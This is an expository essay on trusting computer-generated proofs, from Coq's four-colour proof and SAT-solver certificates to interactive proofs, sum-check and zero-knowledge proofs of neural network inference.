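The formal proof centres on a program called `check_reducible`, which takes a description of a configuration and returns "true" if it finds the configuration reducible. Gonthier wrote it in Coq's own language and proved a lemma that, for every possible input, if the program returns "true", the configuration is reducible. To prove that a particular configuration is reducible, Coq applies the lemma and runs the program. For the largest configurations, the run covers about 20 million cases, but the written proof is only a few lines long.

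Gonthier had to prove that the program is sound. He did not have to prove that it is complete, because Coq would not have accepted the proof if the program had missed one of the 633 configurations.

The formal proof answers Tymoczko's doubt about the program, since people now have a proof that the program is right when it returns "true". They still know only from experience that a computer ran the program and accepted the result.

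Gonthier's proof has about 60,000 lines, but he says that only about 200 of them, which define the real numbers, maps and colourings, matter to someone who wants to know what he proved. The rest "can be read for insight or even entertainment". De Millo, Lipton and Perlis were right that few people would read such a proof, but its correctness no longer depends on readers. Their argument still applies to the definitions, which colleagues have to read and discuss. That is easy for this theorem, but the specification of a large commercial program may be too long for anyone to read carefully.

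A mistake in the definitions can make the theorem false or trivial. If "adjacent" included regions that touch only at a corner, a map of four squares meeting at a point, together with the area around them, would need five colours. The theorem would be false, and Gonthier could not have proved it. But if the definition never counted two regions as adjacent, one colour would be enough for any map. Coq would accept a proof of the theorem, but the result would tell us nothing about maps.

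Robert Pollack argued in "How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof" (1998) that a reader has to ask whether the formal text is a correct derivation and whether its conclusion means what people take it to mean. A simple program can check the derivation, but people have to judge the meaning.

### The kernel and the de Bruijn criterion

Proof assistants contain a lot of code to help users find proofs, and much of it is complicated enough to have bugs. Designers therefore have a small part of the program, the proof kernel, check every proof before it is accepted. One rule in a typical kernel allows it to accept B once it has accepted A and "if A then B". If a faulty search procedure submits B with only a proof of A, the kernel rejects it. Bugs in the search code can prevent users from finding a proof, but they cannot cause a false statement to be accepted as a theorem as long as the kernel works.

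The Dutch mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn, who began the Automath project in the late 1960s, wanted proofs that a simple, separate program could check. A proof assistant meets what logicians now call the de Bruijn criterion if it can write out complete proofs that a sceptic could check with a small program of her own. The written proof is then a certificate, like Pratt's for prime numbers.

*How to Trust A Mathematical Proof* reports that the kernel of HOL Light, John Harrison's proof assistant, has fewer than 500 lines, so a person can check it by hand. Coq's kernel is much larger, but Coq can write out what Gonthier calls a proof witness, which anyone can in principle check independently. The witness for the four-colour theorem is a reasonable size because it records the logical steps but not the computations. An independent checker would therefore have to repeat the reducibility calculations,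 and it would need to run programs quickly to finish in a reasonable time. Coq does this with a built-in virtual machine, which adds to the code that a reader must trust.

### Where the checking stops

Gonthier acknowledged that his result still depended on the processor, the operating system, Coq, and the compiler that translated Coq into machine instructions. He argued that none of these was specific to the four-colour theorem, and that people constantly tested them by using them for other work. Wide use exposes many faults, but the Pentium's users missed its division error for over a year.

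Kernels have had faults as well. "Coq Coq Correct!" (2020), by Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues, reports about one critical bug a year in Coq. One of these made the virtual machine confuse different values when a data type had more than about 250 basic forms. A user could exploit this to prove a contradiction, from which any statement follows. Earlier theorems are not necessarily false, because people usually have to write a peculiar definition on purpose to trigger such a bug. Volunteers have also kept Gonthier's proof working in later versions of Coq, so kernels with known bugs fixed have rechecked it.

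Independent checkers give further protection. Lean is a newer proof assistant that many mathematicians use and that also checks proofs found by AI systems. Chris Bailey wrote a separate checker for it in the programming language Rust. Mario Carneiro wrote another in Lean itself and reported in 2024 that it could check all of Lean's main mathematical library. A false theorem would get through only if every checker accepted the same bad proof. This is much less likely than a fault in one of them, but separate checkers offer no protection if the logic they all implement is contradictory.

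People have also proved kernels correct. Sozeau and his colleagues wrote a checker for most of Coq's logic and used Coq to prove the checker correct, but they had to assume an important property of the logic. They could not have avoided assumptions altogether. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. A consistency proof therefore has to come from a system with stronger assumptions, which people then have to trust.

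The compiler is another possible source of error. Ken Thompson warned in 1984 that reading a program's source text cannot rule out harmful behaviour that a compiler adds when translating it. Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues addressed this in 2022 with Candle, a version of HOL Light. They proved that its machine code accepts only valid theorems. But they checked that proof with another proof assistant, HOL4, and assumed that the processor works as specified, so their check is itself open to criticism, as Peirce said the last act of criticism always is.

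These checks are still useful despite the regress. A false result would survive only if a fault turned a rejection into an acceptance and other kernels, compilers and processors repeated it. A random processor fault is much more likely to crash the program or make it reject a good proof than to make it accept a bad one. By contrast, a single mistake in Appel and Haken's reducibility program could have made it accept a bad configuration, and one mistake invalidated Kempe's proof.

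### A larger proof without a kernel

Formal proof takes a long time. Gonthier reports that the reducibility part took a few months of part-time work, but the underlying theory of maps took a few years. Mathematicians have continued to publish computer proofs of the theorem without formalising them. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses 2,822 configurations, all reducible by the simplest standard test.

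*The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 8,200 reducible configurations. The paper proves that the number of separate places where a large map can be simplified grows in proportion to the map's size, which leads to a much faster method of colouring maps. The programs had to cover more than 2^100 possible neighbourhoods, which were sorted into few enough groups for a 256-core computer to handle within a couple of hours.

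They ask readers to study the algorithms on paper, confirm that the C++ code matches them, and run the code themselves. They did not produce a formal proof because it would require a proof assistant with an accepted formal account of C++, and because the calculation needs a fast language. The second reason is stronger. Gonthier did not need a formal account of Robertson's C programs because he wrote a new checker in Coq's language, but his calculation was far smaller.

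Inoue and colleagues' method is particularly vulnerable to one kind of programming mistake. To build the list of configurations, they repeatedly ran code that reported any neighbourhood without a configuration from the list, added a new configuration for it, and stopped when the code reported no more. If the code mistakenly skipped some neighbourhoods, it would still eventually have reported no more, and a reader who ran it again would get the same result. To catch such a mistake, somebody has to study the code or write a separate program. They also had Gemini, Google's AI model, examine the algorithms and the code, but they warn that this does not guarantee correctness.

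## A 200-terabyte proof from a satisfiability solver

Three whole numbers form a Pythagorean triple if the squares of two of them add up to the square of the third, as with 3, 4 and 5 (9 + 16 = 25). The mathematician Ronald Graham offered $100 to anyone who could settle whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) showed that this is impossible. They found such a colouring for the numbers from 1 to 7,824 and proved that none exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Computer programs generated the entire proof, which takes up almost 200 terabytes.

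A computer can check the colouring in about a second by confirming that each of the 9,465 triples among the numbers up to 7,824 contains both colours. But a proof that no colouring works up to 7,825 has to rule out all 2^7825 possibilities, a number with 2,356 digits.

In every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 have the same colour, and 625 and 7,800 both have the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², the number 7,825 cannot share the colour of the first pair. Since 625² + 7,800² = 7,825², it cannot share the colour of the second pair either, so no colour is left for it. Anyone can check the two sums with a calculator. The hard part is proving that the two pairs have opposite colours in every valid colouring. There are at least 2^1567 valid colourings, because Heule and colleagues found one in which 1,567 of the numbers that occur in triples could take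 either colour.

### How a solver works and what it writes down

They used a satisfiability solver, a program that engineers also use to verify hardware designs. Its input is a formula made of clauses, whose variables can each be true or false. Each clause lists options, such as "a or not b", at least one of which must hold. If some choice of values makes every clause true, the formula is satisfiable and the solver prints the values. Otherwise it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable.

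For the Pythagorean problem, each number has a variable that is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses, one requiring that at least one of the three is red and the other that at least one is blue. The 9,472 triples up to 7,825 give 18,944 clauses.

A much smaller unsatisfiable formula has two variables and four clauses:

- a or b
- a or not b
- not a or b
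- not a or not b

Suppose the solver guesses that a is false. The first clause then forces b to be true and the second forces b to be false, which is a contradiction. So a has to be true, and the solver adds "a" to the formula as a new clause. Now the third clause forces b to be true and the fourth forces b to be false. This contradiction doesn't depend on a guess, so the formula is unsatisfiable. On large formulas, solvers guess, follow the consequences and add clauses an enormous number of times.

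To produce a proof, the solver writes each new clause in a log. For the small formula, the log needs only two lines: "a" and the empty clause, which has no options and so can't be true. A separate program, the checker, reads the log in order. For each line, it assumes that the clause is false, works out what the earlier clauses then force, and accepts the line only if it reaches a contradiction. For "a", it assumes that a is false and finds the same clash over b. For the empty clause, it has nothing to assume, because the earlier clauses already contradict each other.

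The checker can check the log without any information about why the solver tried a before b. Suppose the formula lacks the fourth clause. Making a and b both true then satisfies it, but a faulty solver reports that it is unsatisfiable and writes the same two lines. The checker accepts the first line, "a". At the second line, it derives only that b must be true, which contradicts nothing, so it rejects the log.

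Some useful steps don't follow from the formula. If a valid colouring exists, swapping red and blue throughout gives another, and 2,520 is red in one of the two. Heule and colleagues could therefore add the clause "2,520 is red" without making a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. They chose 2,520 because it occurs in the most triples. Their log format, DRAT, permits such steps under a condition that the checker can test. It also lets the solver delete clauses to save memory, which is safe because removing clauses never makes a formula harder to satisfy.

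### A million cases

The full formula was too hard to solve in one go, so Heule and colleagues used a program to split it into a million cases, each fixing the colours of 12 to 49 numbers. For each case, the solver wrote a log proving that the case had no valid colouring. Another log proved that the million cases covered every possibility, since a valid colouring could otherwise exist in a case that had been left out.

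The work took about 35,000 hours of processor time, or roughly two days on 800 processor cores. An early estimate was 300,000 hours. Heule reduced the time by manually adjusting the numerical settings that determine how the program chooses the next number to split on. The paper calls these settings "magic" constants. Nobody has to justify them, because a bad choice would have made the search slower and the logs longer but could not have made a false step pass the checker.

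Even after compression, the logs took up 14 terabytes, too much to share conveniently, so the team instead published a 68-gigabyte file that lists the cases. With this file, anyone can run the solver again to recreate the logs, which takes about 13,000 hours, and then check them, which takes about 16,000. Cole's factors took far less time to check than to find, but here checking takes about 29,000 hours for a result that took 35,000 to find. It still lets a sceptic confirm the result without trusting the solver.

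She also learns almost nothing about why the result is true. Heule and colleagues describe such proofs as "a giant heap of random information" to a human reader.

### Certifying algorithms

McConnell and colleagues call an algorithm "certifying" if it returns a certificate with each answer, which Blum and Kannan did not require. They also want the checker to be simple and the user to be able to understand why the certificate proves the answer.

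One of their examples is colouring the points of a network with two colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. Suppose a host wants to seat five guests at two tables and keep apart any two who have quarrelled. Ann has quarrelled with Bob, Bob with Cal, Cal with Dee, Dee with Eve, and Eve with Ann. The program puts Ann at the first table, the people she has quarrelled with (Bob and Eve) at the second, and the people they have quarrelled with (Cal and Dee) at the first. It then checks the list of quarrels and finds that Cal and Dee are at the same table.

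If a program printed only "impossible", the host couldn't tell whether it had missed an arrangement that works. A certifying program traces its steps back. It placed Cal because of Bob and Bob because of Ann, and it placed Dee because of Eve and Eve because of Ann. Cal and Dee have also quarrelled, so the five people form a ring in which each has quarrelled with the next. The program prints this ring, and the host can see that people around it would have to alternate between tables, which is impossible with an odd number.

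When a seating exists, the program prints it, so both answers come with a short certificate. A theorem guarantees that the quarrels contain an odd ring whenever two tables are not enough. The host doesn't need to know this theorem, but it matters to the programmer because it means the program will always have a certificate to print.

Kurt Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, who co-wrote the survey, came to this approach through a mistake in their software. Their program library, LEDA, included a test of whether a network can be drawn on paper without any lines crossing. The program showed how to draw the network if the answer was yes, but gave no evidence if the answer was no. In 1993 a researcher sent them a drawing without crossings of a network for which the program had answered no. The published algorithm was correct, and they needed some days to find the mistake in their version. They then changed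 the program so that it supports each negative answer by identifying a part of the network that has one of two patterns that cannot be drawn without a crossing.

Their drawing test has about 900 lines of code, while the checkers for the two answers have 35 and 95. The first certifying version was much slower than the old program, and it took them some time to develop one that was equally fast. McConnell and colleagues point out that a company can keep such a program secret and still give its users good reason to trust the answers, because users need to see only the checker. The checker will reject a wrong answer even if someone has tampered with the program. For problems like these, users can rely on an answer without anyone inspecting the machine that produced it.

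### Why solver competitions require proofs

Satisfiability solvers are complicated programs that rely on delicate optimisations. Researchers who tested them on many randomly generated formulas found faults that made solvers crash, return values that did not satisfy the formula, or give wrong verdicts. Proving a whole solver correct is possible, but *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) explains that solvers built this way are much slower than the best ordinary ones. The low-level code that makes a solver fast is also extremely difficult to prove correct. Checking a log avoids this problem because it places no limit on how complicated the solver can be.

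The field adopted logs gradually. The 2011 rules of the SAT Competition, a regular contest between solvers, listed proofs of unsatisfiability only as a separate track. In 2013 the organisers accepted several proof formats for that kind of track, and in 2014, according to their page *Certified UNSAT* (2014), they accepted only DRAT. A later version of *Certified UNSAT* reports that a few proofs in 2014 exceeded the local limit of 100 gigabytes, so the organisers added a more compact binary format.

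By 2026 the SAT Competition required proofs in its main track. Under its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*, a single wrong answer or incorrect proof disqualifies a solver. The organisers offer several formally verified checkers, listed in the competition's *Output Format*. One is CakePB, which Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) describe in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026* as the verified backend of a more general checker. The parallel and cloud tracks, where solvers can use many processors, do not require proofs.

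### The checker and the translation

With the log, the user has to trust the checker instead of the solver. Heule and colleagues used a checker that nobody had proved correct. A false result would have passed only if the solver had made a mistake and the checker had missed it. This is unlikely, because different people wrote the two programs, but Cruz-Filipe and colleagues wanted to remove the doubt.

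Cruz-Filipe and colleagues did so by making the checker's task easier. In an ordinary log, each line gives only the new clause, and the checker has to search for the earlier clauses that justify it. They designed a format in which each line also lists those earlier clauses in the order the checker should use them. A checker for this format fits into 25 lines of Python. An unverified program adds the extra information, but the worst a mistake in it can do is make the checker reject a good proof. They then wrote a version of the checker in Coq, the proof assistant that Gonthier had used, and proved that whenever it accepts a log for a formula, the formula is unsatisfiable.

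For the Pythagorean proof, the added information increased the logs from 175 to 389 terabytes. Preparing the logs took 1,379 days of processor time. Checking them took 2,608 days, about four times as long as the original check, although the two checks ran on different machines.

This still proves only that the formula is unsatisfiable. It answers the question about Pythagorean triples only if the problem was translated into clauses correctly. If the translating program rounded square roots down to whole numbers, for example, it would count 4, 5 and 6 as a triple, because the square root of 4² + 5² is about 6.4. The extra constraints could make the formula unsatisfiable even if the original problem had a solution. The checker would still accept the proof, because it would be valid for the formula it was given.

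Leaving out a genuine triple would not undermine the negative result, because if no colouring works for some of the triples, none works for all of them. Heule and colleagues dropped 2,136 of the 9,472 triples before the search began. A missing triple could lead the solver to print an invalid colouring, but a user could catch this by checking the colouring against the triples themselves. She cannot check the log against the original question in this way, only against the clauses.

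Heule and colleagues kept this risk small by writing a 19-line translator, short enough for a person to check. In *Formally Verifying the Solution to the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem* (2019), Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp replaced that manual check with a proof. They defined a Pythagorean triple in one line of Coq, wrote a program that generates the clauses, and proved that any valid colouring of the whole numbers would satisfy them. The generated formula matched the 2016 formula except for the labels on variables and clauses. They also proved that the simplifications and the division into cases were sound. They found no mistakes in any of these steps and had not suspected any.

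A few things remained outside the proof. The checker would have been far too slow inside Coq, so Coq had to translate it into an ordinary programming language, and the team replaced Coq's numbers with that language's faster built-in ones. They also had to run the checker separately on 1,000,001 formulas, one for each case and one to show that the cases cover everything. No theorem establishes that they ran it on all of them. Tymoczko had made the same point about Appel and Haken's computer runs.

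Translation errors are a greater worry in industry than in this example. The equation a² + b² = c² is hard to misunderstand, but an engineer verifying a chip has to turn both the design and its requirements into clauses, and either may run to many pages. If she leaves out a requirement, a verified checker won't detect the omission.

### When a true answer has no short certificate

Every satisfiable formula has a short certificate, because the list of values is no longer than the list of variables. Computer scientists doubt that the same is true of unsatisfiable formulas. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, meaning that its length and checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. The question of whether a number is prime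 belongs to both classes, since Pratt's certificates confirm that numbers are prime and factors confirm that they are composite.

Deciding whether a formula is satisfiable is a problem in NP. If it were also in coNP, every other problem in NP would be too, including thousands that researchers have studied for decades without finding short certificates for "no" answers. As Cruz-Filipe and colleagues note, most experts therefore expect that some unsatisfiable formulas have no short certificate of any kind, though nobody has proved it.

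This expectation concerns the hardest formulas of each size, so it does not show that the result about 7,825 needs 200 terabytes. The length of a proof also depends on which steps are allowed. Resolution, the simplest rule that solvers use, combines two clauses such as "a or b" and "a or not b" into "a". In 1985 Armin Haken studied formulas that encode an obviously impossible task, giving each pigeon its own hole when there is one hole too few. He proved that the shortest resolution proof of this impossibility grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Proofs that may define new variables can be much shorter, and DRAT allows such definitions, but somebody still has to find the right ones.

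Heule and colleagues leave open whether their theorem has a proof that people could read. They also conjecture that a limit like 7,825 exists for every number of colours. They consider it conceivable that this conjecture is true but each case has only proofs like theirs, which grow so fast from case to case that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove the conjecture as a whole.

A user who needs a negative answer may therefore face a proof that is too long to store or too slow to check. Storage is the easier problem, because a checker can examine each step while the solver runs, so nobody has to keep the whole log. SAtRes, a research group at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, announced in *FMCAD'26* (2026) the first formally verified version of this method for solvers that run on many machines and share clauses. It took less than 20 per cent longer than the unverified version. SAtRes'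 *TACAS'26* (2026) describes a similar method for solvers that answer a series of related questions. But unless the log was kept, anyone who was not running a checker at the time must repeat the computation to check the answer.

Checking each step as it happens also does not reduce the number of steps. A user with far less computing power than the solver would need a way to be convinced of the result without checking every step. For some problems, she can do this by asking the solver questions it cannot predict.

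## Checking a far more powerful computer by questioning it

A checker with very little computing power can confirm some enormous calculations by asking the machine that did them a few random questions. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1985), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems*, called such an exchange an interactive proof and compared it with a lecture. A lecturer can answer the questions people actually ask, but a proof "written down in a book" has to answer in advance every question a reader might have, as the solver's 200-terabyte log had to.

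In their definition, the machine may have unlimited computing power, but the checker's work must grow no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. An honest machine must be able to convince the checker of a right answer almost every time, and no machine may have more than a tiny chance of getting a wrong answer accepted. These are completeness and soundness again, but each now allows a small chance of error.

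### A coin the machine cannot see

One example uses squares in remainder arithmetic. If you square a number that shares no factor with 15 and divide by 15, the remainder is always 1 or 4, so 4 counts as a square here but 2 does not. Suppose a machine reports that 2 is not a square. To test it, the checker secretly picks a number *r* that shares no factor with 15 and flips a coin. On heads she sends the remainder of *r*², and on tails the remainder of 2*r*². The machine must then report the result of the flip. The number it receives is 1 or 4 on heads and 2 or 8 on tails, so a machine that can recognise squares is right every time.

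If a machine wrongly reports that 4 is not a square, the checker sends the remainder of 4*r*² on tails, which is again 1 or 4, with the same probabilities as on heads. The number contains no information about the coin, so the machine can only guess. The probability of twenty correct replies in a row is about one in a million.

With 15, the checker could list the squares. If the number has hundreds of digits and she doesn't know its factors, nobody knows an efficient way to recognise squares, but she can still run the test because she can still square and multiply. She doesn't have to trust the machine or know anything about it. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff wrote that the checker needs to trust only "the randomness of its own coin tosses". They also designed a more elaborate version that reveals essentially nothing to her except that the answer is right, a property called zero knowledge.

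### Checking a sum without adding it up

Lund, Fortnow and colleagues introduced the sum-check protocol, a way to question a machine about a huge sum, in *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems*. The checker knows a formula and asks the machine for the formula's total over every combination of 0s and 1s in its variables.

For example, the formula *f*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* has the values 0, 0, 1 and 3 for the four combinations of 0 and 1, so the total is 4. The machine and the checker do all the arithmetic modulo 101, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 101.

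1. The machine gives 4 as the total.
2. It adds up the formula over the two values of *y* while leaving *x* open, and sends the result, 4*X*.
3. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 for *X* and gets 0 + 4 = 4, which matches the total. She then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 7. Since 4 × 7 = 28, the machine is now committed to the claim that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 28.
4. The machine sends the formula for *f*(7, *Y*), which is 7 + 14*Y*.
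5. The checker substitutes 0 and 1 for *Y* and gets 7 + 21 = 28, which matches again. She picks another random number, say 5, and gets 7 + 70 = 77.
6. She works out *f*(7, 5) herself. It is 7 + 2 × 7 × 5 = 77, so she accepts the total of 4.

The protocol is useful when a sum is too large to compute directly. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 combinations of values, and a computer that added up the results for a billion of them a second would take about 40 trillion years. With the protocol, the checker needs only 100 rounds, each with one short sum and one random number, and evaluates the formula only once, at the end.

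### Catching a false total

Suppose the machine gives 5 as the total. If it then sends the correct formula, 4*X*, the checker rejects it because 0 + 4 is not 5. To pass this check, it has to send a different formula, such as 5*X*. She picks 7 for *X*, and the machine must now defend the claim that *f*(7, 0) + *f*(7, 1) = 35. The true value is 28, so the false claim about four numbers has become a false claim about two. The machine can pass the next check by sending 7 + 21*Y*, since 7 + 28 = 35. She picks 5 for *Y* and gets 112, which is 11 modulo 101. But *f*(7, 5) is 77, so she rejects the total.

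The false total goes undetected only if one of her random numbers turns a false claim into a true one. The formulas 5*X* and 4*X* agree only when *X* is 0. Both describe straight lines, and two different lines modulo a prime have at most one point in common. So whichever line the machine sends, at most one of the 101 numbers she could pick in each round would leave the error undetected. Over two rounds, the chance that she misses it is at most 2/101, or about 2 per cent.

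Katz's *ZK Proofs* gives a general bound on the chance of accepting a false total: the sum of the highest powers of each variable, divided by the modulus. The checker must also reject any formula with a higher power than the true one could have, because such a formula could match the true one at more points. She can reduce the risk by repeating the exchange, and after five runs it is about three in a billion. A larger prime reduces it even more. For 100 variables that appear at most squared, and the prime 2^61 − 1, a single run has less than one chance in 10^16 of accepting a false total.

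The machine must send each formula before it receives the next random number. If it could predict that the checker would pick 7, it could send 86 + 35*X*. The values at 0 and 1 are 86 and 121, which add up to 5 modulo 101, and the value at 7 is 28, the true value. It could then answer everything else correctly, and the checker would accept 5 as the total. *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol* (2024) uses the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to formalise the argument that unpredictable questions are enough, so that a computer can check it.

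### From sums to almost any question

Sum-check can also confirm that a formula made of clauses is unsatisfiable, the kind of answer that probably has no short certificate in general. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the clause "*a* or *b*" becomes 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*), which is 0 if both variables are false and 1 otherwise. The product of all the clauses is 1 when every clause holds and 0 when any fails. Summing this product over all combinations of values gives the number of ways to satisfy the formula, so the formula is unsatisfiable if the sum is 0. The modulus has to be larger than the number of combinations, because otherwise a sum equal to the modulus would look like 0.

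For the Pythagorean colouring problem, this would take 7,825 rounds. Even with a modulus of more than 2,300 digits, the messages would total only about 70 megabytes, compared with 200 terabytes for the solver's log. But nobody knows how to build a machine that could send them. The solver saved time by ruling out vast groups of colourings at once, but sum-check requires exact totals, and counting solutions is generally thought to be much harder than finding out whether any exist. Some newer work adapts the questions to a particular kind of reasoning program. *iSMC* (2026), for instance, describes a model checker (a program that searches a design for possible faults) that certifies its results interactively.

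Lund and colleagues announced their result in December 1989. Less than two weeks later, Adi Shamir extended it to every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, meaning memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the question. The time needed can grow much faster. One such problem is whether the first player can force a win in a board game whose length is limited by the size of the board. A computer can try every line of play, which may take longer than the age of the universe, but it only has to remember the line it is trying. A written proof may need a reply to every move the opponent could make, which would make it much too long to read. By Shamir's theorem, a checker can still confirm the answer by questioning a machine that knows it.

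*IP = PSPACE* (Shamir, 1992) also covers the other direction, which is easier to prove. Any problem with an interactive proof of this sort can be solved in polynomial memory, because a computer could go through the checker's possible random choices one at a time and work out how often the best possible machine would convince her. The theorem therefore gives the exact limit of what she can confirm by questioning a single machine.

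### No assumption about the machine

Sum-check is sound against every possible machine, so someone who uses it can ignore the hidden counter that Moore's experimenter could never rule out. The counter can harm her only by making an answer wrong, and she will almost certainly reject a wrong answer. She doesn't need to know who built the machine, what it remembers, or how it chooses its replies.

The verifier has to question the machine again about each new answer, as with any output check. She also has to trust her own arithmetic, her source of random numbers and the theorem about the questions, but she can examine all of these without access to the machine.

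### Making the honest machine's work practical

For almost twenty years, these protocols were of little practical use because the machine had to do too much computation. Even on problems that an ordinary computer could solve quickly, the honest machines in the protocols of Lund and Shamir needed more than polynomial time. *Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017), the full version of a paper first presented in 2008, gives a protocol in which polynomial time is enough for a large class of calculations. One of its examples is the Great Internet Mersenne Prime Search, in which volunteers look for primes among numbers of the same form as Cole's 2^67 − 1. A volunteer could report that a range contains no such prime without having searched it, and the organisers want to detect false reports without repeating the search.

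Their method treats a calculation as a circuit of simple operations arranged in layers, with the input at the bottom and the answer at the top. A naive checker could ask for the two numbers that went into the last operation, confirm that they give the answer, then pick one at random and check it the same way in the layer below. If the answer is wrong, at least one of those numbers must be wrong, but she may pick the other. *gkr protocol*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains that she catches the error only if she picks an incorrect number in every layer. With 20 layers, her chance of catching it can be as low as one in a million.

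Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum avoid this by turning the values in each layer into a polynomial, which also has values at other points, just as *f* has a value at (7, 5). If one number in the layer is wrong, the polynomial is wrong almost everywhere, so a random question is very likely to expose the error. The checker then uses sum-check to convert a claim about one layer into a claim about the layer below. When she reaches the bottom, she compares the last claim with the input, which she already has.

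The machine's work now grows only as a fixed power of the circuit's size. The checker's work is roughly proportional to the length of the input times a factor that depends on the number of layers and the logarithm of the circuit's size. For a calculation with a trillion operations in 100 layers, that factor depends on 100 and on about 40, the base-2 logarithm of a trillion.

The method saves little if each operation has to wait for the one before, because the circuit then has nearly as many layers as operations. The checker also needs a short description of the circuit. Without one, she must first read the circuit, which takes as long as running it, and her notes from that reading are safe to use for only one check. In 2012, Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler built the first working system based on the protocol.

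### Models trained to prove their answers

A trained model's accuracy is usually measured as an average, which doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes training a model to give an answer and then convince a fixed checker that it is correct. The checker has a high probability of rejecting a wrong answer to any question from any model, however the model works inside. The model's success rate at proving its answers is still an average across questions.

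This method has been tested on the greatest common divisor, the largest whole number that divides two given numbers. For 91 and 35 it is 7, and a proof consists of the numbers 2 and −5. The checker confirms that 7 divides both 91 and 35 and that 2 × 91 − 5 × 35 = 7. Any number that divides both 91 and 35 must also divide 2 × 91 − 5 × 35, which is 7, so no common divisor can be larger than 7.

Amit and colleagues trained small language models, each with 6.3 million parameters, on pairs of numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs.

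| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | none |
| Answers with proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Answers, proofs and intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The checker for this problem never accepts a wrong answer, so every answer with a valid proof was correct. A rejection is much less informative. For the model trained on answers with proofs, about 97 per cent of the answers the checker would have rejected were right. Adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the usual method for finding the two numbers in the proof, to the training examples eliminated most of these false rejections. The models also proved answers that required more steps than their training examples showed, so they weren't just copying those steps.

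The theory allows for a long conversation, but in this experiment the checker asked no questions. The model supplied two numbers and the checker did some arithmetic, so the proof was an ordinary certificate. The problem was also one that computers can solve almost instantly. The experiment therefore shows that a network can learn to produce certificates, but not how well it would answer unpredictable questions about a hard problem.

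Rewarding a model when a checker accepts its output, known as reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, has since become a common way to train large language models. Amit and colleagues regard it as an implementation of their own method. This training can make correct answers more frequent, but users get assurance about a particular answer only if somebody also runs a checker on it.

When each model handles one task, each task needs its own checker, which people can write only if they can specify exactly what counts as a right answer. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) studies checkers that are themselves trained networks. These might handle tasks that nobody can specify, but the user then needs some reason to trust the trained checker. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person who may make mistakes while questioning a language model. The classical theorems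 don't cover this case, because they assume that the checker carries out every step exactly.

### Proving which network produced an answer

A company that sells access to a large neural network could secretly run a cheaper one. To rule this out, the company can publish a commitment, a short code that binds it to the network's weights (the numbers learned in training) without revealing them. With each answer, the company supplies a proof that the network with those weights produces this output from this input. In *NanoZK* (2026), the company proves each layer separately so that many processors can share the work, and each layer's proof takes up about 6.9 kilobytes. The customer's program compares the published commitment with the one for the advertised model.

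Such systems usually give a weaker guarantee than sum-check alone. A machine with unlimited power could find different weights with the same code, so the proof is convincing only if the company's computing power is limited. *State of the Art Report* (2023) calls a system with this restriction an argument, to distinguish it from an interactive proof.

Some arguments also need no conversation. In the Fiat-Shamir method, the machine calculates the checker's "random" numbers itself by feeding its own messages into a fixed scrambling function. This would be unsafe with a modulus of 101. A machine trying to pass off 5 as the total in the earlier example could try all 100 suitable lines, with a better than even chance that for at least one of them the function would return the one number that hides the error. A huge modulus makes this search impractical, but Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum call it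 highly questionable whether any actual function can fully replace random choices.

Sum-check suits neural networks because most of their computation is multiplication and addition. But proving a run still takes far longer than the run itself. *DiFR* (2025) gives the overhead of two earlier systems, one of which, zkLLM, uses sum-check. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports a time for zkLLM on a smaller network, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) tests the DeepProve system. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) focuses on proving how a model was trained but includes times for a single pass through a network.

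| System | Network | Amount proved | Proving time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose compiler | LLaMA-2, 7 billion weights | one token (a word or part of one) | 2,646 seconds | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 13 billion | one pass | 803 seconds, plus 986 for the commitment | *DiFR* |
| zkLLM | LLaMA-2, 7 billion | one run | 388 seconds | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* |
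| DeepProve | GPT-2 Large | 16 tokens | 526 seconds | *Bits Under ZK-LLM* |
| zkLLMPoT | 13 billion | 512 tokens | 131 seconds | *zkLLMPoT* |

These times come from different hardware and cover different amounts of work, so they don't give a reliable ranking. But they show that people can now prove a pass through a medium-sized network in minutes. In zkLLMPoT's tests, a network with 104 times as many weights took only 8.3 times as long. For networks with just over a billion weights, more than half the time went on softmax, which turns scores into proportions and can't be computed by adding and multiplying alone.

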